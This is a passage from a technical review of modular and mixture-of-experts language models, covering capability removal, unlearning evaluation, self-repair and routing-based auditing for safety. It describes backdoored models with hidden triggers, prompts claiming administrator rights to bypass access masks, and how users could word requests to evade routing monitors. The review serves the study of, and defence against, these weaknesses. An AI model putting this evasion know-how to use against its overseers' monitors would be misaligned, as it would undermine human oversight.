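The size of the effect depends on the probability $p$ that the model gives the correct next word, because training pushes that word's score up with a strength of $1 - p$. Suppose the core alone would give "capsid" a probability of 0.2, but the module raises it to 0.9. The push on both the core and the module then falls from 0.8 to 0.1. Filtering uses no such module, and in DEMix the virology expert does not run on text without its label, so in both cases the general parameters get the full push.

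The labels start the division of labour between modules, and ordinary training extends it to unlabelled text, so the specialisation is partly assigned and partly emergent. Something similar happened in the networks of Sandbrink and colleagues, where a path that had begun to specialise responded faster to its own task.

Shilov and colleagues found partial support for absorption by measuring how strongly each example would change each group of weights, relative to the size of those weights. Unlabelled Spanish changed the forget weights much more than English did. But the two languages changed the retain weights by similar amounts, whereas under absorption Spanish should change them little. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Roland and colleagues have not directly tested whether absorption explains their result.

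Absorption also makes a module's boundary harder to control. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one number in a model's hidden state, that number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Florida. A virology module could similarly absorb unlabelled text about vaccines. Absorbing it would help if the text were dangerous, but otherwise deleting the module would remove useful knowledge. The half-labelled test also left labels off all kinds of document, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss unusual ones. These might resemble the labelled examples less and so be harder for the module to absorb.

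### Serving different users from one model

GRAM's modules work well together. The virology score was the same whether the virology module ran alone or with the other three, although training never switched on all four for labelled text. The adapters performed worse when several were active. GRAM's modules can also run at partial strength. As the researchers raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, its domain's compute ratio rose steadily to about 1 and general performance stayed the same.

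Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, set a stricter standard called non-interference. Take two training sets that are identical in every domain a user may access but differ in the others. If $M_D(a, x)$ is the output of a model trained on data $D$, for a user with permissions $a$ and a request $x$, then

$$D =_a D' \;\Rightarrow\; M_D(a, x) = M_{D'}(a, x)$$

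where $=_a$ means that the two datasets agree on everything the user may access. The hidden data must have no effect at all. A router trained on all the data can break this rule even if it only ever picks permitted experts, because its choices among them may reflect the hidden data. Tiwari and colleagues therefore choose and combine experts using only information from the permitted domains.

GRAM does not meet this standard, because virology text updates the shared parameters in about half of its batches. FlexOlmo comes much closer when its owners skip the optional router tuning. Strict separation protects a company's private documents well, but it doesn't ensure that a user lacks access to a capability, since the model may also learn it from the permitted data.

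Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, applied access control to existing MoE models. They added 16 private experts to each of the last two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and trained only those experts, using examples of software tool use. Trusted software outside the prompt decides whether a user has permission. Before the router picks its top experts, a mask excludes the private experts for users without permission and the original experts for users with it. If the permission is missing or malformed, the private experts stay excluded.

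The researchers tried to get around this in 64 scenarios, for instance by claiming in the prompt to be an administrator. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the system should have denied access. A low-rank adapter of about the same size, with a similar permission check, ran 1,225 times when it should have been off. That is only 0.04 per cent of its normal use, and it may be a fault of the implementation rather than of adapters in general.

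The private experts did not always improve performance. They raised the score on one tool-use test from 50.7 to 72.0 per cent and on another from 56 to 61, but on a third test, which the researchers had held back until the end, the score fell from 15.0 to 14.4. Huang and Singh also stress that hiding the private experts doesn't remove knowledge from the public model. If the original Qwen model had learned dangerous virology, every user would still have access to that knowledge.

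### Entanglement and untested conditions

No training rule can fully separate a dangerous capability from a useful one if both depend on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues argue that filtering would have to remove a lot of general biology to stop a model from working out how to make a weapon, and that routing could in principle isolate something narrower. But GRAM's virology label covered virology research papers in general, including harmless ones.

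The evaluations of gradient masking and GRAM measure how well a model predicts text. Prediction error usually tracks performance on tasks, but a model could predict virology papers badly and still give useful answers to some dangerous questions. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to get meaningful scores on WMDP, the usual test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers also expect that a user could restore some of the missing ability by putting the relevant information in the prompt, as with filtered models.

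Developers train their models further after this stage to follow instructions and behave well. Roland and colleagues do not know whether that would strengthen the separation or weaken it by letting shared parameters relearn part of what only a module had held. No one has shown that the favourable trend continues beyond 5 billion parameters. The strongest current models are far larger, and their developers would have to build GRAM into a much more complicated training system before knowing whether it worked.

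## Checking whether a removed capability comes back

After deleting a module or making a model unlearn a subject, developers usually give the model a multiple-choice test on the forget set and count a score near chance, 25 per cent, as success. A model can reach that score and still have the capability, or be able to regain it easily. Its weights may still hold the knowledge while a change elsewhere keeps it out of the answers, which is suppression rather than removal. Another part of the network may hold a second copy that the test questions don't activate. Or the knowledge may be gone, but enough related knowledge of biology may remain for a little further training to rebuild it.

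Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what the weights reveal. One of their examples is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If $Y$ is the year given in the training data and $U(\theta)$ is the model's weights after unlearning, the fact is gone only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Apart from random variation in training, the weights would then be the same whichever year the data had given. A suppressed model merely fails to state the year. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

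### What a score of 26 per cent can rule out

Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest. Its expected score $a$ is

$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4} \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}$$

A score of 0.26 would mean that the model knows roughly 1.3 per cent of the answers. But scores also vary by chance, with a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$ for accuracy $a$ on a test of $n$ questions.

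*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses a cleaned-up version of the WMDP biosecurity test with 868 questions. With that many questions, the standard error is about 0.015, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around a score of 0.26 runs from 0.23 to 0.29. At the upper end, $k$ is about 5 per cent, or 45 questions. The score is strong evidence that the model knows less than a tenth of the answers, because a model that knew a tenth would score about 0.325 on average. But a model that knows nothing and one that knows one answer in twenty could both score 0.26. If those 45 questions all concerned the same laboratory technique, the model would still know that technique.

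A smaller test can rule out only larger values of $k$. With 157 questions, the size of Deeb and Roger's test sets, the upper end of the interval is 0.33, so $k$ could be as high as 10 per cent. A test would need nearly 13,000 questions to distinguish knowledge of 1 per cent of the answers from guessing by the usual margin.

The calculation also assumes that a model without the knowledge scores 25 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original biosecurity questions. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left the 868. A score of 26 per cent on the original test may mean that unlearning disrupted how the model handles such questions, whether or not it also disrupted its knowledge of biology. A model that answered "A" every time would score about 25 per cent however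 much it knew. Pal (2025) concludes in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates the success of unlearning because it ignores what the model writes.

### The relearning test

A relearning test has to distinguish knowledge that was already in the weights from knowledge that fine-tuning adds. In 2024, Deeb and Roger did this by using facts that reveal almost nothing about each other. They fine-tuned an unlearned model on 628 of these facts and tested it on 157 others. The fine-tuning data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so any large improvement should come from knowledge still in the weights.

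They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a dense model, and unlearned it by gradient difference, by RMU or by training on wrong answers. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events and a set of WMDP questions without overlapping content. Unlearning used plain text, while relearning and testing used multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates with up to six passes through the data and reported the best result, since an attacker could also try several settings. They measured

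$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after relearning}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning}}$$

Among models that kept at least 95 per cent of their accuracy on retained material, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88 per cent with every unlearning method. Relearning restored much of the forgotten material even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained material to 25 per cent.

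This ratio counts lucky guesses as recovery. If the original model scored 70 per cent, a model that only guessed would have a recovery rate of 36 per cent, and a model with a rate of 88 per cent would have regained about 81 per cent of the original margin over guessing. The conclusion stands, but a low recovery rate is easy to mistake for partial recovery when the model is only guessing.

Deeb and Roger also tested the method on a model that was certain to contain hidden knowledge. They taught it the birthdays of invented people by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell from 98 to 35 per cent, although the first half still held the facts. Retraining the model on other birthdays raised accuracy to 83 per cent. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 per cent after fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself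 taught it little.

The test has limits. If unlearning hides each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts may not bring back the others. The test also doesn't suit a skill such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts. And results for invented facts may not carry over to real ones. When the model had learned the birthdays by fine-tuning, unlearning by gradient difference or by training on wrong answers worked well, with recovery rates below 35 per cent.

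### Controls and the recovery curve

Facts that look independent can still share patterns, so training on some can improve accuracy on others. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 questions about fictional authors who were invented after the model was trained. The model could not have known anything about them, yet its accuracy also rose on questions about other authors in the same dataset. Without a control model that never knew the facts, an evaluator could mistake this improvement for recovered memory. In another experiment, relearning tended to need fewer examples when their format matched that of the unlearning data, so a test in only one format can miss hidden knowledge.

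But new learning can't explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues cite a model that scored 29.9 per cent on WMDP's biosecurity questions after RMU. Fine-tuning it on five examples from the retain set raised the score to 62.4 per cent, close to the original model's 64.4. Five examples could hardly have taught the model the answers to roughly 400 more questions.

A relearning test therefore needs two controls that receive the same fine-tuning as the treated model. A model never trained on the material shows how much the fine-tuning teaches, and a model trained on everything shows what full recovery looks like. The evaluator plots each model's score on held-out questions against the amount of fine-tuning data. If the treated model quickly approaches the fully trained one while the never-exposed model improves slowly, the knowledge was probably suppressed rather than removed. If the treated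 and never-exposed models improve at similar rates, the test has found no hidden knowledge, but if both improve quickly, removing the capability offers little protection because it is easy to learn.

Training a control model that never saw the removed material can cost too much, as it did for GRIP's developers. If the material is recent, a model that predates it can serve as a cheaper control, as Phi-1.5 did.

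The control matters for judging newer unlearning methods. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that resists relearning better than gradient ascent or NPO, but not as well as retraining without the forget data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a closer match: after one variant was fine-tuned on a tenth of the forget set, it still performed much like a model trained only on the retain set. Both experiments tested whether particular answers returned, which is narrower than testing whether a capability such as virology returned.

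### Distillation after unlearning

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model is safe once its answers match those of a model that never saw the material to be removed. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then used distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output probabilities, on both the bilingual model and a model with random weights. Both learned to match the English-only model almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English.

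The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for up to 500 steps, using several learning rates. The formerly bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the new model took about as long as the English-only one. The same pattern appeared in an experiment where models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The models' outputs had been nearly identical before relearning, so no ordinary test of their answers could have revealed the difference.

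This suggests a practical method that doesn't need a never-exposed model. The developer applies an existing unlearning method, then trains a new network to imitate the resulting model on unlabelled text, a step called distillation. The new network copies the behaviour but not the knowledge hidden in the old weights. In some of Lee and colleagues' tests, it resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. But the initial unlearning has to work well. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation was less effective after RMU than after MaxEnt. RMU had left 62 per cent accuracy on the problems to be retained and 6.8 per cent on those to be forgotten, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for MaxEnt.

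To save compute, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting again from random weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha \beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ is its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $\alpha$ gave more resistance to relearning but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched data filtering with 60 to 80 per cent of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

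The result on hazardous knowledge was weaker. The method made Gemma 2 2B relearn WMDP material more slowly, but it also lowered MMLU performance by an average of 4.88 per cent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, using text amounting to only 0.015 per cent of the original training corpus. A developer could also distil a mixture-of-experts model after deleting some of its experts, but these experiments used only dense models.

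### Data filtering as the benchmark

O'Brien and colleagues set the standard for durable removal with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. In the last phase of training, another version used a classifier to keep some harmless documents that the keyword filter would have dropped. Neither version noticeably harmed unrelated abilities.

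The researchers then fine-tuned the models on hazardous-biology papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models still knew much less of the material than an unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The test in which GRAM matched filtering used far less data, about half a million tokens per domain.

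Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use that knowledge when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with abstracts in the prompt. A model with access to web search could find such documents itself. The developer of a closed model could use this weakness to restrict the capability to vetted users by giving only them access to the documents.

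More precise filtering has a larger initial effect. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. The initial effect of filtering grew with model size. Token filtering was ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as an unlearning method.

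Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and also trained against them, taking one gradient-ascent step on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary steps. They then measured how much medical text from PubMed each model had to be trained on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows the results for models with about 1 billion parameters.

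| Method | PubMed tokens needed | Compared with document filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20× |

The effect of filtering lasted through 305 million tokens of fine-tuning in O'Brien and colleagues' study and 0.10 million in Glarou and Jaggi's. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first study tested factual questions and the second measured how well a model predicts medical prose. The studies also differed in model size and subject. Fine-tuning on PubMed teaches the style and vocabulary of its articles along with their facts, so prediction error can recover long before factual knowledge does. A developer who reports only prediction error could therefore underestimate how durable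 a removal is.

The table also shows that slow relearning does not by itself prove that a capability is absent. A model that needs 20 times as much text as a filtered one must contain some obstacle to learning, since the filtered model saw no more medicine in ordinary training. An attacker might find a way around that obstacle. A very bad score before fine-tuning also does not predict how well the removal will last. In one comparison of small models, the error on PubMed rose by 10.99 when ordinary training and suppression shared the optimiser's running statistics, and by 0.47 when they kept separate ones. Yet the two models needed almost the same amount of fine-tuning to recover.

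### Self-repair

A capability can also survive the removal of a part without further training. In self-repair, later parts of a network behave differently when an earlier part is missing and make up for some of the loss. Self-repair differs from a router choosing substitute experts in the same layer, and it occurs in dense models too.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how later layers compensate for a disrupted one in a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the original answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 per cent of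 the lost score. Training that randomly switches parts off can't explain the effect, because this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

where the direct effect is what the head itself adds to the correct word's score. If a head adds 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the later parts have made up 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Perhaps 30 per cent of it came from normalisation, a step that rescales the hidden state. Removing a head tends to make the hidden state smaller, so rescaling amplifies whatever remains.

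Self-repair can mislead a developer who tests one module at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three heads in GPT-2 small that help the model choose the right name in a sentence. The right name originally led the wrong one by 2.57, and removing all three heads changed that lead by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensated. Removing the three heads and these backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. A developer who saw only the small initial change might conclude that the three heads were unimportant, and the backups would also look unimportant if tested in the intact model.

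Gong and colleagues therefore measure each part's effect before and after removing the suspected module, and look for parts whose effect grows. This method scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67. The search requires a suspected module to start from, and the experiments covered only attention heads.

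Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on when a component is removed. They gradually weakened the signal from neurons that help four models judge statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Most of these had already been counteracting the signal, and did so less as it weakened. If this holds more widely, developers may be able to use the weights to identify components likely to compensate before deleting anything.

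The size of self-repair may be different for experts, which also have the redundancy within layers that *From Observation to Intervention* measured.

### A checklist for removal

A developer should set the thresholds before running these checks and run them on questions that were not used to choose the module or unlearn the capability.

| Check | Result that counts as failure |
|---|---|
| Test the retained abilities. | They fall by more than the agreed limit, so the low forget score may reflect general damage. |
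| Test the forget set with enough questions, and estimate what an ignorant model would score. | The upper end of the confidence interval allows more remaining knowledge than is acceptable. |
| Ask for the same knowledge in other formats and languages, including written answers. | The model does clearly better than a never-exposed model in any of them. |
| Look for parts that matter more once the module is gone, and remove them as well. | The capability falls much further, which means that backups were still supporting it. |
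| Fine-tune on unrelated, harmless text. | The capability returns. |
| Fine-tune on some of the forgotten facts and test on others, with both controls and several learning rates. | The model recovers faster or further than the never-exposed model. |
| Repeat with as much data and compute as a realistic attacker might have. | The model reaches a dangerous level, even if the never-exposed model does too. |
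| Supply relevant documents in the prompt. | The model gives dangerous help, and its users could obtain such documents. |

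## Auditing a model through its experts

A developer who cannot remove a capability cleanly may still want to know when the model uses it. Mixture-of-experts models seem well suited to this because the router's choices show which experts ran for each token. The usefulness of this information depends on what the auditor wants to conclude from it.

### Three audit tasks

The least demanding task is to find which part of the model to inspect. Errors here mostly waste time. If routing statistics put ten experts on a shortlist and nine are irrelevant, ablation will rule out the nine. But the shortlist needs good coverage, because nobody will examine an expert it leaves out.

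Monitoring means noticing, while a model is in use, that an unexpected part of it is active. A monitor can miss a lot and still be useful. If it has a 50 per cent chance of catching each attempt, independent of the others, it will catch 97 per cent of users who try five times. False alarms are the main constraint, because nearly all requests are harmless and someone has to check each alarm.

Certifying that a capability was not used requires a very low miss rate. Suppose an auditor reviews every flagged request and certifies the rest as clean. If the traffic includes 100 uses of the capability and the monitor has a 95 per cent chance of catching each, the chance that it catches all of them is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, the monitor could miss only about one use in 2,000. To demonstrate so low a rate, the auditor would have to test the monitor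 on about 6,000 known uses without a miss, and those uses would have to include every way the model can exercise the capability.

### Descriptions as a guide to where to look

Written descriptions of experts could help with the first task, since an auditor could search them for the word "virus". The best descriptions so far, from Lasy and colleagues, had F1 scores of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. For each expert, a language model used the description to judge which of 100 passages had activated it, when 15 of them really had. The score is

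$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of flagged passages that really used the expert, and the recall $R$ is the share of passages using the expert that the language model flagged. The final figure averages this over all experts.

For one version of the method on gpt-oss-20b, precision averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64. At those averages, a typical description would correctly identify about 10 of the 15 passages and wrongly flag about 11 of the other 85. Such descriptions can suggest where to look, but they are far too inaccurate for monitoring a model. Descriptions written from whole passages captured more of the expert's activity, with a recall of 0.81, but their precision was only 0.30.

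The score also doesn't measure whether the descriptions mention rare subjects. Each description summarises 45 features, and the method assigns each feature to at most one expert. With 32 experts per layer, the descriptions for a layer of gpt-oss-20b use 1,440 of the dictionary's 131,072 features, or about 1 per cent. A feature for dangerous viruses could easily be missing. If it influenced the routing to several experts, only one description could include it, and an auditor who found that expert might overlook the others.

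Because routing statistics are poor guides to causal importance, the auditor should follow up every lead with ablation. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* gives an example from a version of OLMoE that researchers had altered to behave differently when the input contained a trigger. Masking the expert most associated with the trigger cut the rate of triggered behaviour from about 99.8 to 23 per cent, while masking comparable experts had little effect. However, the trigger activated the same route in the unaltered model, where it did not affect the output. An auditor who looked only at the route might therefore not have been able to tell which model had been altered, and the researchers had the advantage of knowing the trigger.

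### Flagging a mismatch between subject and experts

Wang and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between a question and the active experts should be investigated, but they did not test this. Their measurements of EMO's expert use on 24 kinds of web page suggest a way to do so. A monitor could average the router's shares over an answer, find the kind of page with the most similar expert use, and raise an alarm if it didn't fit the question. The monitor would use EMO's later layers, which separate subjects best.

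Many mismatches would be harmless, such as when a user asks for a poem about prime numbers or puts a sum in a story. The proposal also does little against ordinary misuse, because a model that answers a question about dangerous viruses with its virology experts produces no mismatch. It is better suited to catching the model doing something other than what the user asked.

### Detecting harmful requests

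Other researchers have trained detectors on routing data without first working out what any expert does. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Manipulating*, tested this on two models that accept images as well as text. After the model has read a request, their detector collects the router's scores at the last token in every layer into one list, $x$, and calculates

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

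where $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled requests and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. For Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, $x$ contains 6,144 scores. The system refuses any request with a probability of at least 0.4.

The table shows this model's error rates. For harmless requests, an error is a refusal, and for harmful requests it is a failure to refuse. The hidden-state probe is a similar detector that uses the model's final hidden state instead of the router's scores.

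| Request | Model alone | Routing detector | Hidden-state probe | Routing detector not trained on this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3.0% | 5.5% | 9.5% | – |
| Harmful only when image and text are combined | 50.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 32.0% |
| Harmful image with harmless text | 84.5% | 14.5% | 15.5% | 83.4% |

The routing detector caught every request with harmful text. On the second model, Kimi-VL, it refused 12 per cent of harmless requests. It also reduced the model's score on a general test from 43 to 37 per cent, presumably by refusing ordinary questions.

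The last column matters most for an audit. When the researchers left one kind of harmful request out of training, the detector missed up to 83.4 per cent of requests of that kind. It caught every request in two other sets, but those sets contained only harmful requests, so a detector that flagged everything would have done equally well.

The information the detector uses is spread across the router's scores, so its success does not show that it found a module for harmful content. With the scores of only eight randomly chosen experts per layer, it wrongly refused 10.7 per cent of harmless requests and missed 17 per cent of requests with a harmful image. With 64 random experts per layer, it did almost as well as with all 128. Routing can therefore help a monitor even in a model without clean modules.

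In *RouteScan*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) proposed a way for an outside auditor to check requests without reading them. While the model processes a prompt, the graphics processor starts more threads for experts that receive more tokens. The cloud provider records these thread counts and passes them to the auditor, who analyzes them with a detector similar to Yang's. Lv and colleagues tested the method on four models and two types of processor, each time training the detector on several collections of harmful prompts and testing it on another. For comparison, they made a harmless version of each harmful prompt by replacing the malicious words.

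The reported AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, ranged from 0.92 to 0.998 (chance is 0.5). Detectors trained partly on prompts disguised by one jailbreaking method also recognised prompts disguised by two others, with an AUROC of at least 0.95.

At a fixed threshold, accuracy ranged from 85 to 98 per cent. The false-alarm rates can be calculated from the accuracy and F1 scores because the test sets contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite on one type of processor, the detector wrongly flagged about 0.2 per cent of harmless prompts in one collection and missed about 9 per cent of harmful ones. In another collection, it caught every harmful prompt but wrongly flagged 22.5 per cent of harmless ones. The detector ranks prompts well, but an auditor could not know in advance how many false alarms to expect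 at a given threshold.

In a test with invented medical prompts, an attacker could not recover any exact names, dates or clinical values from the thread counts. The attacker could still tell to some extent whether a prompt concerned cancer (AUROC 0.75), so the method reduces the loss of privacy but does not eliminate it.

Replacing the malicious words in a prompt often changes its subject too, so the detector may partly be detecting dangerous subjects rather than harmful intentions. *RASET* (May 2026) found that routing follows topic, while safety behaviour can change with little change in routing. A monitor that uses only the routing may therefore fail to distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker asking about the same virus.

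The overall pattern of expert use can also be nearly identical for harmless and harmful prompts. *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compared ten prompts of each kind in Mixtral, which has 256 experts. The 176 most-used experts accounted for 80 per cent of routing on the harmless prompts, compared with 174 on the harmful ones, and most experts were used for both. An auditor who only compared usage charts would probably see no clear difference. Trained detectors can still get better results because they can combine thousands of small differences, but 20 prompts are too few to train one.

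### Unusual inputs and false answers

Routing is a weaker guide to whether an input is unusual. The natural signal is the entropy of the router's shares, which is high when no expert gets a much larger share than the others. In *Variational Routing*, Li and Wicker (2026) fine-tuned Granite, a small model, on elementary science questions and tried to recognise questions from other tests. Router entropy had an average AUROC of only 0.65. Training an additional network to estimate the uncertainty in each expert's score raised the average to 0.75. With this network, the AUROC was about 0.84 for questions about medicine and law but only 0.61 for a set of easy science questions. *Spend Experts Where You Are Unsure* (2026) reports similarly modest figures of 0.64 to 0.67 for several routing methods.

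Li and Wicker also showed that the router's choice of experts can be unstable. When they added a little random noise to a Qwen model's input, the experts chosen with and without the noise had a Jaccard overlap of 0.53. With a tenth as much noise, the overlap was 0.94. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever a particular expert becomes active could therefore react to small, meaningless differences between inputs.

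In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) trained a classifier to detect false answers from six measures of routing and expert output, along with measures of the hidden states and attention. The training data were answers to news questions from 2024 and 2025. On questions from 2026 and four other datasets, the classifier's average AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma 4 and 0.88 for OLMoE. HaluNet, an earlier method that does not use routing, scored 0.90 and 0.85, so the routing measures may have added little.

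No single routing measure worked well on both models. The entropy of expert use over an answer had an AUROC of 0.88 on Gemma but 0.61 on OLMoE. Router entropy had an AUROC of 0.33 on Gemma, so it tended to be lower when the answer was false. An auditor cannot assume that a warning sign in one model means the same in another. Collecting all the measures made generation take about 2.5 times as long.

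False answers differ from deception, in which a model represents the truth but outputs something else. None of these studies tested a detector on deliberate deception.

### Routing compared with the whole hidden state

A router's scores come from the hidden state, so they cannot contain anything that the hidden state lacks. If $P$ is the router's matrix and $h$ the hidden state it receives, a detector that gives the scores the weights $w$ calculates

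$$w \cdot (P h) = (P^{\top} w) \cdot h$$

The right-hand side is a linear probe, a detector that reads the hidden state directly. Every linear detector based on one layer's router scores is therefore equivalent to some probe on the same layer. The reverse isn't true, because a probe can also use information that $P$ discards.

Yet in Yang and colleagues' experiment, the routing detector had a slightly lower overall error rate than the hidden-state probe (4.4 per cent compared with 5.3), probably because it used all the layers and the probe used only the last one. The detector made fewer false refusals but about the same number of misses, so part of the difference could also come from where the researchers set the threshold. The probe's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.989. A probe that used every layer would be a fairer comparison and might well do better than either.

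Sparse autoencoders are another way to read the hidden state. Lasy and colleagues cite research suggesting that autoencoder features are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for detecting known ones, for which ordinary probes often work better. An auditor might therefore use autoencoder features to find out what an unfamiliar model can do, and probes to monitor for a known danger. Probes need labelled examples, but so do the best routing detectors.

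The main advantage of routing records is that they take much less storage than hidden states. A model with 48 layers that picks 8 of 128 experts in each makes 384 choices per token, which take 384 bytes to store. If each hidden state contains 2,048 two-byte numbers, storing those from every layer takes about 197,000 bytes per token, roughly 500 times as much. A developer could therefore keep routing records for months and search them when a new kind of misuse was discovered. An outside auditor may also be allowed to see expert loads but not prompts or hidden states.

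### When misuse is rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if misuse is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, and a monitor is right 95 per cent of the time for both harmful and harmless requests. The probability that a flagged request is really misuse is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0019$$

In a million requests, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 attempts and flag 49,995 harmless requests, so only one alarm in 527 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about one harmless request in 10,500. Yang and colleagues report false-refusal rates of 5.5 and 12 per cent, which are hundreds of times higher.

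The same monitor could still be a good first filter. Suppose a slower check, perhaps a large model that reads the whole conversation, catches 99 per cent of misuse and wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000.

| Procedure | Requests the slow check reads | Misuse caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing monitor alone | 0 | 95 | 49,995 |
| Slow check alone | 1,000,000 | 99 | about 1,000 |
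| Routing monitor, then slow check | 50,090 | 94 | about 50 |

The combination catches almost as much misuse as the slow check alone, with about 5 per cent of the work and far fewer false alarms. These figures assume that the two checks make independent mistakes, but a harmless question about viruses is likely to trigger both, so there would be more false alarms in practice. A probe on the hidden state takes little compute and could also serve as the first filter, so routing has a clear advantage only where hidden states are unavailable or impractical to keep.

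### What routing does not show

A routing record omits much of the computation, including the shared experts' contribution and, in most models, the attention layers. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner for hidden triggers that relies on patterns in the model's attention heads and output probabilities, neither of which appears in a routing record.

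The hidden state also carries information past the experts from layer to layer, along a path called the residual stream. Each router responds to only part of this information. If a router turns 2,048 numbers into 128 scores, at least 1,920 independent directions in the hidden state have no effect on those scores. A later router may respond to some of the information in those directions, but none has to. A record of only the chosen experts loses more detail, because two inputs with different scores can lead to the same choice.

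An expert's activity is also ambiguous, because many experts hold unrelated features. If an expert handles both laboratory methods and cooking recipes, a record that it ran doesn't show which of the two was involved. Monitoring a combination of experts, as the trained detectors do, reduces the ambiguity, but the auditor then no longer has a simple explanation for each alarm.

These gaps are acceptable in a first filter, because other checks can catch some of what it misses. They are much more serious if an auditor treats an inactive expert as proof that the model did not use a capability. Another expert may store the same knowledge, or the attention layers and shared experts may be enough for the capability. A user who knows about the monitor may also find wording that makes the router choose other experts.

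Modules with labelled content give a more definite record, but only of their own activity. If the virology switch in a GRAM model was off, the virology module did not run, but the core may still have supplied some virology. To draw a conclusion about the capability, the auditor has to mask the experts being monitored and test whether the model can still do the task. If it can, the experts' inactivity is no evidence that the model did not use the capability.
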